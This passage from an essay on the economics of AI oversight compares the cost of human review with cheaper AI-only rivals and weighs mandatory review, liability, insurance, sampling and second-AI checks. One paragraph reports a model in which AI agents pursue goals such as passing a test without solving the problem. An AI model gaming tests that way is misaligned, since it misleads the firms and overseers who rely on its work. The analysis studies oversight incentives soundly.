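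Adding slack to the second example would postpone the drop. Suppose a firm with human reviewers has a unit cost of $50, and the unit cost of AI-only firms starts at $60 and falls by $2 a year. Without slack, AI-only firms start to undercut the firm with reviewers after five years. If it can give up $5 of slack per unit, it lasts another two and a half years. If AI-only firms' costs fall by $5 a year instead, the same slack adds one year.

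### Making the rival pay too

A law that requires every firm to review its AI's work removes the disadvantage. With full automation, both firms in the first example would spend $50, and their customers would still pay much less than when people did all the work. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory oversight among their proposals, but they expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow richer than those with it.

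The example supports the first of these worries. A firm that secretly stops reviewing saves about 2 percent of its costs when it has automated 5 percent of its work, and 80 percent when it has automated everything. A rule that is easy to enforce today could therefore become much harder to enforce as AI takes over more of the work.

Requiring more review may also achieve less than expected. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents pursue partly the firm's profit and partly something useless to it, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Pursuing the useless goal also raises the risk of a loss that harms everyone. If all firms spend more on verification, the agents do more useful work, which increases demand for workers. Wages then rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and the agents shift partly back toward the useless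 goal. Pinter finds that more verification doesn't necessarily make people better off by itself, but that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. The result assumes that agents respond to profit, which some AI systems may not do.

Liability instead changes the firm's loss per error. If a faulty installation plan does $5,000 of damage but the engineering firm pays only $1,000 of it, review saves the firm $12 a plan, which is less than its $40 cost. If a court would make the firm pay the full $5,000, review saves it $60. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will verify too little whenever liability is imperfect, because they keep the gains from unchecked AI and leave part of the risk to others. Liability also does little to deter a firm with few assets. A startup with $50,000 in the bank can't pay for $1 million of damage, and it may be the competitor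 that began without reviewers. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer has its own reasons to ask who checks the work.

### Customers who pay for checking, and cheaper checks

The hope of repeat business can lead sellers to check an AI's answers even if customers never see the checks. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* models this with sellers who choose each time how carefully to check. Suppose skipping a $4 check raises the chance of losing a customer by 10 percentage points. The seller will do the check if the customer's future business is worth at least $40, for example 20 more jobs at a profit of $2 each. Competition then can't push the profit below $2 a job, because customers would expect a cheaper seller to skip the check.

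Without this $2, which looks like slack in the accounts, the seller would have no reason to check. The arrangement works only if customers notice mistakes and know whom to blame. A client whose equipment doesn't fit will notice, but a rejected loan applicant may not.

Catalini and colleagues go further and expect verification to become a firm's main competitive advantage. Once anyone can produce plausible work for almost nothing, customers may pay for someone to certify it and accept the blame if it is wrong. That seems likely for installation plans, where the buyer has a lot to lose, and less likely for brochures.

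Reviewing only a sample of the work would cost less and narrow the gap. If reading everything costs 40 percent of a task's old cost, reading a sample of 17.5 percent costs 7 percent, which keeps the ratio from passing 1.70 at any level of automation. But if reviewers catch 60 percent of the mistakes they read, they would find only about a tenth of all mistakes, unless the firm can tell which work is risky and sample more of it.

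Having a second AI do the reading costs even less. If each of two AI systems misses one mistake in ten, and their misses are independent, only one mistake in 100 gets past both. If they miss the same mistakes, one in ten still gets through, and the firm has paid for a second check that adds confidence without catching anything more. Catalini and colleagues warn about this kind of false confidence.

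They also expect human reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior jobs that AI is taking over. If this doubled reviewers' pay, checking the 17.5 percent sample would cost 14 percent of what the task used to cost. At full automation, the firm's costs would then be 2.4 times those of a rival that checked nothing.
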